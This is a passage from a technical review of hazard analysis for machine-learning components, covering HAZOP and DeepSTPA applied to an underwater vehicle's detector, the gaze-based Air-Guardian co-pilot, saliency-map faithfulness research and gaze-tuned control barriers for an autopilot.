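| Inner | Feature extraction: wrong extraction | Information from the image is lost | A pooling layer, which condenses the image data, has unsuitable settings | Choose another type of pooling, or do without it |

The row about the camera could come from a HAZOP of any camera-guided machine. The labelling row makes a better case for HILLS because it connects a problem in the water with a mistake someone made while labelling data, perhaps months earlier, and suggests a check on that work. The inner-level rows are less convincing. Their remedies are mostly general advice on network design, such as adding layers when the network extracts features imprecisely, and would apply equally to any image classifier. Another remedy is to use explanation methods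 to locate the source of a wrong output. That may help engineers repair the network afterwards, but it won't stop the vehicle from acting on the wrong output.

### From a wrong label to a collision

A wrong label can cause harm only once the network helps to steer a vehicle, so Qi and colleagues call the problems they find below the system level "latent hazards". To judge whether a latent hazard matters, the team has to connect it to something the vehicle might do. For example, if someone labels a batch of oil barrels as docks, the network could learn the mistake and identify a barrel as the dock during a mission, and the planning software would then steer the vehicle into it.

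Qi and colleagues suggest comparing guide words to find such connections. If the same word appears at two levels, or if one word includes the other, as "no" includes "part of", the team should consider whether the entries are related. This partly works for the barrels, since "wrong label" matches a "wrong value" in the data that the vehicle uses. But "wrong" also matches wrong training settings and wrong feature extraction, so the comparison does little to narrow the search. It is also easy to miss links between entries with different guide words. For example, if the training data contains too few images of docks in murky water, the deviation is "less" data, but the result during a mission may be "no" detection.

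The direction of cause that Qi and colleagues suggest also doesn't fit every hazard. They propose that when levels share a guide word, the higher-level entry may be the main reason for the lower-level one. This fits a camera that sends no data and so leaves the vehicle with no localisation. With the mislabelled barrels, the cause runs the other way, from development up to the vehicle. The paper recognises this direction elsewhere, when it attributes system-level hazards to polluted data or too little training. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that their matching method works only in the ideal case where the words are identical.

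Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, with illustrative probabilities, that connects attacks, causes and remedies at the lifecycle and inner levels. They suggest setting the probability of an attack to 100 percent if no other node leads to it. The network could then help a team reason about an attack's effects, but not about how often to expect one. Real probabilities would have to come from system knowledge and experts, and Qi and colleagues leave the use of such networks in HILLS as an open challenge.

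The case study produced causes and remedies that an analysis of the vehicle's hardware and software alone would miss. It also identified the erratic path as a possible priority, because that hazard came up at several nodes. However, the paper includes no experiment to test whether the listed causes lead to the listed hazards, such as training the network on mislabelled images and observing where the vehicle goes. The paper shows that a team can complete a HAZOP of a learned component, but not that doing so makes the vehicle safer.

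### Adding a fault tree and a reliability estimate

Dong and colleagues used HILLS as the first stage of a longer analysis of the same kind of vehicle. They simulated a small robot with eight thrusters and a stereo camera in a virtual wave tank. The robot had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage, and finish its mission by docking. Before the HAZOP, they specified that a successful mission required the vehicle to recognise every asset due for inspection, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the assets and dock reliably.

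The team could then compare deviations with these requirements. In one row of the HAZOP, the detector misclassifies an object and sends a "wrong value" to the path planner. The vehicle may then steer erratically, come too close to an asset, hit it or fail to inspect it. The remedies include a minimum detector reliability for critical objects, but the HAZOP gives no figure.

Engineers can use a fault tree to set a limit on misclassifications. HAZOP rows don't convert directly into a tree because a single deviation can have several causes and consequences, so Dong and colleagues first wrote out chains of events. In their example, misclassifying an asset leads, through several intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. Engineers can derive the limit by working backwards from an acceptable probability of that loss, as Pai did for missed signs. They can also try different combinations,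 such as a less reliable detector with a better backup.

The remaining task was to estimate how often the detector does misclassify its input. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that everything inside it should have the same label. Their integral for the chance of a misclassification then becomes a sum:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. They first demonstrated the calculation on artificial data, with points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' misclassification rates was about 0.0030. Weighting the cells by how often inputs fell in them raised the figure to 0.0049, because the network's mistakes tended to occur near the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common.

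The method needs several shortcuts for underwater images. Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, so the space of possible images would have far too many cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues used another network to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimated from these how common images of that kind were. They sampled the images and measured how often small disturbances to the pixels changed the detector's output. This approach assumes that the collected images represent those the vehicle will record in use.

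By this measure, adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed images, made the detector more reliable. But average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 across the six objects in the test images, and from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage. A team that looked only at the overall probability might choose the adversarially trained detector for a mission that ends in the docking cage. The HAZOP's remedy guards against this by requiring a minimum reliability for each critical object.

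Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a wheeled robot that detects traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the mean score from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a large loss of accuracy can cancel the gain in reliability.

In their analysis of the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues did not set a probability for the top event. They wanted to base it on the record of human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but found too little data and urged the industry to start collecting it. They also assessed only classification, so the tree has no estimates for an object detector's other necessary functions: locating objects, detecting them in time and keeping track of them.

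They also count only the image in which an object first comes into view, so that they can treat successive inputs as independent. This avoids the problem of Pai's twelve images of the same runway sign without solving it. If the detector misses the docking cage in that first image, the vehicle's safety depends on what happens in the next few images, and they left the functions that cover those for later.

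### From HILLS to DeepSTPA

HILLS seems to have had no published application in 2025 or 2026. Its lead author, Qi, had already moved the idea from HAZOP to STPA. In 2022, Qi and colleagues had preferred HAZOP because it was easier to carry out and explain. But *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) called STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems and introduced an extended version, DeepSTPA.

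The paper surveys 31 earlier studies that applied STPA to systems with learned components. According to its summary table, only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. DeepSTPA includes both, and also the layers inside the network, so it keeps the three levels of HILLS without naming them as such. It also keeps "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" as types of unsafe action.

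DeepSTPA's main improvement is in the links between levels. It treats developers as controllers, whose actions include designing a reward or choosing training settings. In an example with a car's emergency brake, a developer leaves secondary goals out of the reward, and the trained brake later gives the wrong command. Arrows in the diagram run from the reward to the training, then to the finished model, and then to the car. An analyst can follow these arrows backwards instead of comparing guide words. Qi and colleagues also applied DeepSTPA to the underwater vehicle's detector. They judged it more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and more difficult, using verbal ratings instead of counts of hazards.

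### An intent that nobody wrote down

At the inner level of HILLS, the design intent is hard to state. "Wrong extraction" implies a right extraction, but no engineer decided which features the network should use to recognise a dock. If the team calls the features wrong only because the output is wrong, the row adds little to "the network misclassifies an object". "Less data" is similarly hard to judge, because nobody knows beforehand how many images of a dock are enough. A team also can't call an attention map's weight on a region "too low" without deciding what it should be.

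The team can avoid much of the difficulty by writing intents for everything around the network. "The vehicle stays at least two metres from the pipe" is a clear intent for the system, and "every image of a barrel has the label 'barrel'" is one for labelling. People can understand both without knowing anything about the network's internal features.

Still, the developers could meet every such intent and get a network that recognises docks by something irrelevant, such as the walls of the pool where they collected the images. Dong and colleagues guarded against this by collecting their training images in a simulated pool larger than the tank they used for testing. This worked as a kind of intent, since it required the detector to recognise the objects in different surroundings, but somebody first had to suspect that the pool might matter.

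Human vision can provide a more general standard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) bases its reliability requirements on the principle that a vision system should recognise an object in an altered image if a person still can. To decide which changes are relevant to safety, the study uses 954 of the 1,470 entries in an existing HAZOP of computer vision. It leaves out entries about the algorithm because they do not involve changes to the image. The requirements can therefore cover a blurred or badly lit dock without specifying how the network should work internally.

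This standard is probably the best available for a detector. A person can look at a blurred image and say whether it shows a dock, which gives a right answer to compare with the network's. The standard is less useful for a model meant to detect what people overlook, or to select which of several visible things an operator should look at first.

### Deviations that nobody imagined

Even when the intent is clear, a guide word is only a prompt, and people may think of nothing in response. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes completeness as a common worry in hazard analysis, and gives the example of "stuck open", a phrase analysts often apply to valves. The phrase is useful because engineers already know that valves stick. Learned components are newer, so engineers have less experience to turn into prompts.

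Analysts have had to adapt the guide words for one application after another. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) concluded that HAZOP seemed unsuitable for automated vehicles without changes, because the standard had no guide words for their tasks. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts the words for a robot that assists with breast imaging. It uses SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP used to find deviations in the flow of information between components. SHARD follows a stricter procedure than HAZOP, but according to the study, its success still depends on analysts who think creatively.

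One way to reduce this dependence is to do the imaginative work once, thoroughly, and share the result, which is how the HAZOP of computer vision behind the human-vision requirements began. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied guide words to the whole process of seeing, from the light sources to the algorithm. According to a summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts in computer vision spent a year on the analysis and produced more than 900 entries, and others could add to the list.

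Some entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* use a simple word to identify a less obvious hazard. For example, "more" light sources leads to overexposed images, as most people would expect, but also to too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that rely on them. A team working on the underwater vehicle might consider murky water and darkness but not the effect of several lamps lighting the dock at once.

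Zendel and colleagues also tested the list. They compared how six stereo vision algorithms, which estimate distance from two images, performed on the listed hazards with how they performed on average. The algorithms did clearly worse on the hazards, so the experts had identified real difficulties. The HILLS case study did not establish this about its own tables. The test can't show how many difficulties the experts overlooked, but the list had grown to 1,470 entries by 2022, which suggests that nine specialists working for a year had left many out.

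Statistical testing can find mistakes without anybody predicting their cause. If Dong and colleagues' sample includes an image of a dock from an unusual angle and the detector misclassifies it, the mistake counts towards the estimate even if no HAZOP table lists "unusual angle". Engineers can then look at the image and add a row for it. This works best for fairly common conditions. A rare condition may never appear in the sample, and one missing from the simulator can't appear at all.

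Language models are another possible source of ideas. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose using them to automate parts of a modified STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps, because hazard analysis is slow and relies heavily on experienced specialists. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model could support the early stages of a HAZOP of a portable water production system. Such equipment is much closer to HAZOP's origins than a trained detector is, and engineers have written far more about how it fails, so success there would tell us little about whether a language model could anticipate what a detector had failed to learn.

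A team can also test its reviewers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for people who make safety decisions about advanced AI systems. In one, they have 90 minutes to find unrecorded weaknesses in a safety argument, without automated help, using the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". In another, they look for two or three serious errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. A HILLS team could do the same with its own tables, for instance by removing the labelling row and asking a colleague what is missing. This would roughly show how much the colleague overlooks, although it only tests for errors that somebody has already imagined.

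## A co-pilot that compares the pilot's gaze with its own attention

Yin, Chahine and colleagues built an experimental system called Air-Guardian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and describe it in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (2022). Air-Guardian compares the pilot's gaze with a map of the image regions that influence its own neural controller, and shifts control of the aircraft towards the controller when the two differ. This depends on some answer to where a pilot should be looking at a given moment. People would find it harder to agree on that than on whether a picture shows a dock, where they usually can agree.

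Many protection systems intervene when an aircraft is already close to a limit, such as a minimum height. Tracking the pilot's attention might give an earlier warning, because a pilot can look away from an obstacle some time before the aircraft drifts towards it.

### From two maps to one command

The pilot and the controller, which Yin and colleagues call the guardian, receive the same images. The guardian's convolutional layers pick out visual features, and a dense layer combines them. A recurrent network, which keeps some memory of earlier images, then produces the control command. For the simulator, the team trained the guardian to imitate two hours of expert flying.

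Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed VisualBackProp as a debugging tool for self-driving cars. It produces a saliency map for each image. Each convolutional layer yields a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that are high wherever the layer responded to something. VisualBackProp averages each stack into one grid. It enlarges the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats this until the result is as large as the image. A region is therefore bright only if every layer responded there. In the researchers' tests, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds per image, fast enough to run during a flight.

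An eye tracker supplies the pilot's side of the comparison. The system reduces each map to its weighted centre,

d = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where xᵢ is the position of pixel i and wᵢ is its weight in the map. If the two centres are further apart than a threshold, a switch I changes from 0 to 1. An optimisation step, the cooperative layer, then chooses the command that goes to the aircraft. For a single control at a single moment, it minimises

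a(u − h)² + I · b(u − g)²

where u is the final command, h is the human pilot's, g is the guardian's, and a and b set how much each counts. When I is 0, the aircraft does what the pilot commands. When I is 1, the result is the weighted average (ah + bg) / (a + b). If b is nine times a, and the pilot steers 10 degrees left while the guardian steers 10 degrees right, the aircraft steers 8 degrees right. Equal weights would send it straight ahead, which could be the worst choice if the two were steering round opposite sides of the same obstacle. In the simulator tests, either the pilot or the guardian had full control, which avoids such compromises.

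### Tests with six people

Six people with no training in the task flew a simulated fixed-wing aircraft through a low canyon, collecting waypoints and avoiding obstacles. Yin and colleagues chose beginners because the guardian, with its limited training, was no better than a professional pilot. Each person flew ten rounds alone and ten with the guardian. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46 to 23 percent and the average reward rose from 0.31 to 0.49. One waypoint was worth 0.5, so even the assisted flights averaged less than one waypoint each.

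Collisions fell by half, but the experiment doesn't show that comparing attention caused the drop. It had no condition in which the guardian flew alone or took over at random for the same share of the time. If the guardian flies better than a beginner, any rule that gives it control for part of the flight could reduce collisions. Yin and colleagues also tuned the threshold to balance the pilot's control against overall performance. They do not report the order of the rounds, which matters because beginners improve with practice.

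The published p-value for the collision rates is 0.0004. If the rates are shares of the 60 rounds in each condition, there were about 28 collisions in one condition and 14 in the other, and a standard comparison of proportions gives a p-value of about 0.007. Even this comparison assumes that each person's ten rounds are independent.

The team also tested the system on a real quadrotor, which six people flew towards a red camping chair. Each made eight flights with the guardian and eight without. With the guardian, the drone's largest distance from the direct route was about 17 percent smaller on average (p = 0.05), and its top speed was about 29 percent lower, a much clearer difference. A lower speed makes a collision less dangerous, but the guardian may simply have learned to fly slowly.

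The main field results also seem to come from flights that didn't measure the pilot's gaze. Yin and colleagues first used the saliency map of a second network, trained on one pilot's flights, as a stand-in for the pilot's attention, and reported their field experiments with eye tracking in a supplement. That map doesn't change when the person flying looks away, so such flights can't test whether the system detects a distracted pilot.

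### A HAZOP of the attention comparison

The HAZOP below is an illustration, since Yin and colleagues do not report one. Its node is the attention comparison. The design intent is to give the guardian control within one second whenever the pilot is not attending to what matters for safe flight, and at no other time. The one-second limit is invented.

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
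|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No comparison takes place | Sunlight blinds the eye tracker | The switch keeps its last value and a distracted pilot stays in control | Treat lost gaze as a state of its own, with a warning to the pilot |
| Less | The calculated difference is too small | The guardian's map has two bright spots, and the pilot is staring at the empty space between them | The pilot keeps control while ignoring both | Compare whole maps instead of their centres |
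| Other than | The two agree on something irrelevant | A shiny roof attracts the pilot's gaze and dominates the guardian's map, while a power line crosses the route | The pilot keeps control and flies into the line | Check every command against an obstacle sensor that doesn't use the camera |
| Other than | The difference reflects good judgement, not distraction | The pilot is watching an approaching aircraft of a kind missing from the guardian's training data | The guardian takes control from the only one aware of the danger | Give a cue before any takeover; let the pilot override it |
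| Part of | The comparison covers only the view ahead | The pilot checks the fuel gauge | A routine glance triggers a takeover | Include the instruments; allow for glances of normal length |
| Late | The takeover comes after three seconds | A filter smooths the gaze data too heavily | The guardian receives an aircraft that is too close to the canyon wall to turn | Measure the whole delay; trigger earlier at high speed |
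| Reverse | The guardian takes over when the two agree and withdraws when they differ | A programmer enters the inequality the wrong way round | Attentive pilots lose control and distracted ones keep it | Test the switch on both sides of the threshold |

The reversed inequality actually occurs in the paper. In the text, the guardian takes over when the difference exceeds the threshold, but the printed equation sets I to 1 when the difference is at or below it. The software in the tests presumably followed the text. A HAZOP team could find this mistake in an afternoon, and fixing it requires no knowledge of the network.

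The "less" row follows from measuring only the distance between centres. If the guardian's map has equally bright spots at pixels 100 and 500, its centre is at pixel 300. A pilot looking at pixel 300 is at distance zero, even if nothing is there, while a pilot looking straight at one of the spots is 200 pixels away. Yin and colleagues partly avoid this by using a type of recurrent network whose map has one clear focus on the waypoint. A more common type of network gave them maps with many highlights, and they note that other designs would need more than the distance between centres.

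Agreement on the wrong thing is the most serious deviation in the table, because agreement switches the protection off. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee safety unless the guardian also checks the pilot's commands when its attention agrees with the pilot's. They suggest adding safety constraints and using a network to estimate the features those constraints need from the image. That would help if the pilot and the guardian both overlooked a power line that was visible in the image. But if glare hides the line from the camera, it may be a common cause of failure for the pilot, the guardian and the constraints. A radar or laser sensor would then be a better safeguard than another network on the same camera.

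Suppose, using invented figures, that the pilot is distracted 2 percent of the time, and that the guardian takes over in 90 percent of distracted moments and 10 percent of attentive ones. It would then take over from a distracted pilot in 1.8 percent of all moments and from an attentive pilot in 9.8 percent, so about 84 percent of takeovers would interrupt an attentive pilot. Many of these interruptions would do no harm if the guardian flies well. The dangerous ones would happen in unusual situations, where the pilot has good reason to look somewhere unexpected and the guardian has the least relevant training.

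When the system is wrong, a cue does less harm than a takeover. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), military mission commanders in a simulated command centre performed better when an eye tracker triggered visual cues to guide their attention. Most participants (88 percent) did not notice the cues. Commanders supervising drones have more time than a pilot flying through a canyon, so a cue alone might come too late for the pilot. Pilots also need to know who is flying. According to MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation*, feedback on Air-Guardian included a suggestion for an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes control.

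HAZOP therefore works well for the switch, the timing and the eye tracker. It is harder to apply to "what matters for safe flight", which nobody has specified. Air-Guardian uses the guardian's saliency map in place of a specification and treats the pilot's gaze as a measure of awareness, although people can look at something without taking it in. When the two disagree, a team can't judge whether that is a deviation without knowing whether the pilot or the guardian is right. The saliency map helps them decide only if it shows what the guardian relies on.

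### What VisualBackProp leaves out

A saliency map with this property is called faithful. It reflects what the model does, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts with what a person would do given the same input.

Some good evidence supports VisualBackProp. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied it to PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. They used its map to divide each of 200 images into salient objects, with a margin of 30 pixels, and background. Shifting the salient objects sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it much less. This is better evidence than a plausible picture because they altered the input and measured the result. But they reported medians, which can hide a minority of images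 where the map was wrong.

Air-Guardian also differs from PilotNet in having memory. VisualBackProp's developers say it estimates how much each pixel contributes to the last convolutional layer. Air-Guardian's dense layer and recurrent network come after that layer, so the calculation does not directly involve them. If an engineer reversed the sign of the final command, the aircraft would steer towards obstacles instead of away from them, but the map for any given image would not change. The map also would not show that the guardian was still responding to something from an earlier image.

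Yin and colleagues' mathematical argument for the system's safety makes a related mistake by treating the saliency map as the controller's gradient, the rate at which the command changes as the image changes. They conclude from this that a pilot whose map is close enough to the guardian's can fly as well as the guardian. But VisualBackProp multiplies activations, and its developers state that it is not based on gradients. Even true gradients would not support the conclusion, because two controllers can have identical gradients while one always steers ten degrees further left.

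### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A saliency map can look convincing but barely depend on the network it is supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, from the output layer back, to see whether the map changes. The other compares the map with one from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

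Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the network had lost everything it had learned. These maps still looked reasonable because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any image without a trained model. An engineer judging them by eye could easily have approved them.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images partly explained why trained and untrained networks produced similar maps. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps don't prove that the method is bad. They designed tasks in which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the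 espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, and both pictures for an untrained one. They still accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they worry that a method can pass such a test too easily for the result to mean much.

Their reply doesn't support using VisualBackProp in Air-Guardian. The weight test first randomises the recurrent network and the dense layer, and this would leave the VisualBackProp map unchanged whatever the images contained. But their method of building tasks with a known answer would be useful. Engineers could put two waypoints in the simulated canyon, train the guardian to fly to only one of them, and check which one the map highlights.

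### Attention weights as explanations

If the guardian were built on a transformer, its attention weights could supply the map instead. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined such weights in models for language tasks and found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different weights that produced equivalent predictions, which suggests that the original weights were not the reason for the predictions.

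In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the claim depends on the definition of explanation and that a fair test must involve the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a diagnostic that measures how useful a set of weights is outside the original model. The alternative weights did poorly on this diagnostic even when they reproduced the model's predictions, so the learned weights had captured something the alternatives had not. *There is More to Attention* (2025) cites an intermediate view, that attention can be one explanation of a model's behaviour without being the only one.

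For a safety argument, it matters whether changing the highlighted region changes the output more than changing another region of the same size. This varies between models. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) found that attention did identify the regions that mattered for one vision-language model on a visual benchmark. Hiding the regions that the model's attention had picked out reduced its accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while hiding the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7 percent.

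The method for turning weights into a map also matters. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared four methods by removing image patches in order of supposed importance, then in the reverse order. On two-object images from a standard collection, attention rollout, which combines raw attention weights across layers, scored 0.15 for faithfulness, while the other three methods scored between 0.40 and 0.46.

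In these removal tests, a photograph with patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may drop partly because the picture is strange. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, lists other choices that affect the result, such as the size of the patches and what replaces them. Bojarski and colleagues' sideways shifts may have produced more natural pictures, but they still left visible breaks in the road scene along the edges of objects.

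Even a faithful attention map does not indicate that the output is correct. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that a sharply focused map indicates a trustworthy answer in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between correctness and the number of separate regions in the map was 0.001. Attention was still necessary, since hiding the most attended 30 percent of patches reduced the accuracy of two of the models by 8.2 and 11.3 percentage points. A classifier using attention from every layer of one model predicted correctness to some extent, but much less well than one using the model's other internal values.

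These models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and answered questions about pictures, so the figures don't transfer to a flight controller. But they do weaken one of Yin and colleagues' arguments for Air-Guardian's design, that the clear focus of their network's map is a source of robustness. A guardian can focus clearly on the waypoint and still steer badly towards it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) records a similar failure in models that describe pictures, which sometimes attend to the right object but give it the wrong attribute.

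### Human gaze and GPT-4o's maps

Air-Guardian also relies on the assumption that a match between a human's attention map and a machine's is reassuring. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, measured how closely such maps match. Ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday places for ten seconds each. Some pictures showed possible dangers, such as vehicles or obstacles. Wang and Vallejo averaged the students' gaze into one map per picture and compared it with a map from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

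The correlation between the maps averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the pictures. GPT-4o's map gave a higher value to a place where people looked than to a place where they didn't about 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Three other models also did better than chance, and Gemini Pro had the highest average correlation, at 0.57. GPT-4o can therefore predict roughly where people will look in an ordinary scene without specific training on eye-tracking data.

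Wang and Vallejo call GPT-4o's output "risk heatmaps", but they prompted the model to predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing, and to return 20 to 25 weighted points. The prompt's list of priorities included hazards, but also faces, animals and readable text. The heatmaps are therefore predictions of human gaze. They don't show which parts of the picture the model relied on to make those predictions, or which it would rely on if it had to steer a robot through the scene.

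The students weren't looking for risks either. They expected to choose their favourite and least favourite pictures afterwards. No expert had marked the dangers, so a place that drew attention from both the students and GPT-4o might be a hazard or something harmless, such as a face.

Part of the match could also come from a habit of looking at the middle of a picture. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple map that was bright in the centre predicted human gaze well, but that its models still matched human gaze after allowing for this. Wang and Vallejo report no such comparison, and their prompt asked for a mild bias towards the centre.

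A closer match with human gaze doesn't reliably make a model better at its task. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) offers evidence that it can help. Training a model's attention towards human gaze raised the overlap between the two from 42 to 68 percent, and the paper attributes better performance across its tasks to this increase. But *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) also trained a model, as a control, on gaze recordings shuffled so that they belonged to the wrong pictures. That model's attention hardly matched human gaze, yet its accuracy was 55.8 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the model trained on the correct recordings.

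*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) tested the connection by removing attention heads from language models. An attention head is a unit that computes its own set of attention weights, and a large model has thousands. In all 17 models studied, one family of heads tended to attend to the same symbols in a pattern puzzle as people did. Removing 800 of these heads from a 70-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 heads at random typically reduced it to below 50 percent. Pinier and colleagues caution that other heads may have compensated for the loss, but resemblance to human gaze was a poor guide to which heads mattered most for the model's accuracy.

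A guardian could be less useful if its attention map resembled human gaze too closely. If the map predicted ordinary human gaze perfectly, it would match the pilot's gaze whenever the pilot overlooked something that most people overlook. The guardian could then detect a pilot looking at a phone, but not one who had missed a thin grey wire against a grey sky. To test whether it can help with hazards like the wire, a team would have to place them where people rarely look and count how often the system responds in time.

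## A safety barrier that loosens while the operator is watching

Air-Guardian uses gaze to decide who controls the aircraft, whereas in a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, an autopilot does all the flying and gaze only affects how aggressively it may approach danger. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tests the system on a simulated military patrol. The operator, who need not be a pilot, looks for enemy ships among neutral ones. The aircraft has to fly fairly close to a ship to classify it, but it takes damage inside the circular weapon zone around each enemy ship. The operator can redirect the autopilot at any time by setting a new waypoint on a map.

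### The barrier

The autopilot keeps out of the zones with a control barrier function, a formula that turns the aircraft's current state into a single number, h. This number is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In the simplest case, h is the distance to the zone. The autopilot may only use commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive setting. As the aircraft approaches, dh/dt is negative, and the inequality limits the closing speed to α times the remaining distance. At the edge, h is zero and the aircraft may not move inwards at all.

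Suppose that α is 0.1 per second. An aircraft 1,000 metres from the zone may approach at up to 100 metres per second, but at 100 metres the limit falls to 10 metres per second. If α is 10, the aircraft can keep approaching at 100 metres per second until it is 10 metres from the edge. (These distances are invented, and the simulated aircraft can also turn, which complicates the formula.)

The autopilot first computes the command that would best follow the route. A solver then searches for the closest command that satisfies the inequality. Far from any zone, the closest such command is usually the original one, so the barrier has no effect.

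### From gaze to α

Engineers choose α once for an ordinary barrier. A low value leads to slow, wide detours, and in the group's earlier work such barriers lengthened missions by as much as 20 percent.

Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, had already let α vary during operation. Their robots kept a measure of trust in each neighbour, based on how much room it left, and allowed trusted neighbours to come closer. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues replaced trust with the operator's gaze. Eye-tracking glasses record where the operator is looking, and α changes according to

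dα/dt = k · α₀ · s

where s is 1 if the operator is looking at the mission display and −1 otherwise. The constant α₀ is 0.1, the value in the ordinary barrier, and k is 5. The software keeps α between α₀ and 100 times α₀, so the barrier is never tighter than the ordinary one. If time is in seconds, α takes about 20 seconds to cross its whole range. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second would travel two kilometres in that time.

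This rule has no learned components. The team considered pupil size and how long the eyes rest on one spot, but decided gaze location was the most direct measure for this task. The rule assumes that an operator looking at the display is attentive and has good situation awareness, and that one looking elsewhere is not attentive.

Both assumptions can be wrong. The operator has to report each enemy ship by radio, but looking at the radio panel counts as inattention, and so does looking out of the window at the sea. *Attune* (2026), which introduces a tool for annotating robot operators' attention, points out that eye tracking alone can't determine why someone's attention shifted. Tightening the barrier for an operator who is using the radio mostly causes delay. It is more dangerous to relax the barrier for someone who is looking at the display but hasn't noticed the zone ahead.

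### Tests with 21 people

Each participant flew with three autopilot behaviours at two task loads. The low load had 15 ships and a simple rectangular flight pattern. The high load had 20 ships and a ladder-shaped search that needed more supervision. Five participants had a pilot's licence, but none had experience of this kind of mission.

| Autopilot behaviour | Barrier | Mean mission time | Aircraft damage | Reported workload |
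|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | None | 229 seconds | Likely, especially at high load | Highest |
| Collision Avoidance | α fixed at 0.1 | 367 seconds | Almost none | Lowest |
| Adaptive Collision Avoidance | α from 0.1 to 10, depending on gaze | 241 seconds | Almost none | In between |

Missions took 60 percent longer with the ordinary barrier than with no barrier. With the adaptive barrier they took 5 percent longer, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.73). The difference between the two barriers was significant (p < 0.001).

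The adaptive barrier therefore saved a lot of time without much additional damage. But the experiment doesn't show that tracking attention was necessary, because it had no condition with a looser fixed barrier. The ordinary barrier fixed α at the tightest value available to the adaptive one. If participants spent most of the mission looking at the display, the adaptive barrier's α was probably usually well above that value, and a fixed value of 2 or 5 might have saved just as much time without an eye tracker.

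In a few missions the aircraft took damage despite a barrier. Participants had changed the waypoint while the aircraft was at the edge of a zone and flying at maximum speed, and the solver found no command that satisfied the inequality. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues report this for both barriers but don't give separate counts. They expect operators to become more careful near the edges with experience. But participants had no visual cue to which barrier was active, so even a more careful operator wouldn't have known how close the autopilot would fly to a zone.

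### The guarantee and its conditions

The argument for this design is that the barrier is safe at every setting. If the aircraft always approaches a zone as fast as the inequality allows, the distance shrinks as h₀ · e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting distance. This never reaches zero, whatever the value of α. Parwana and colleagues proved a more general version in which α changes smoothly over time. A mistake about the operator's attention might therefore bring the aircraft closer to a zone, but not into it. This is an advantage over Air-Guardian, where misreading the pilot's attention can leave the wrong party in control.

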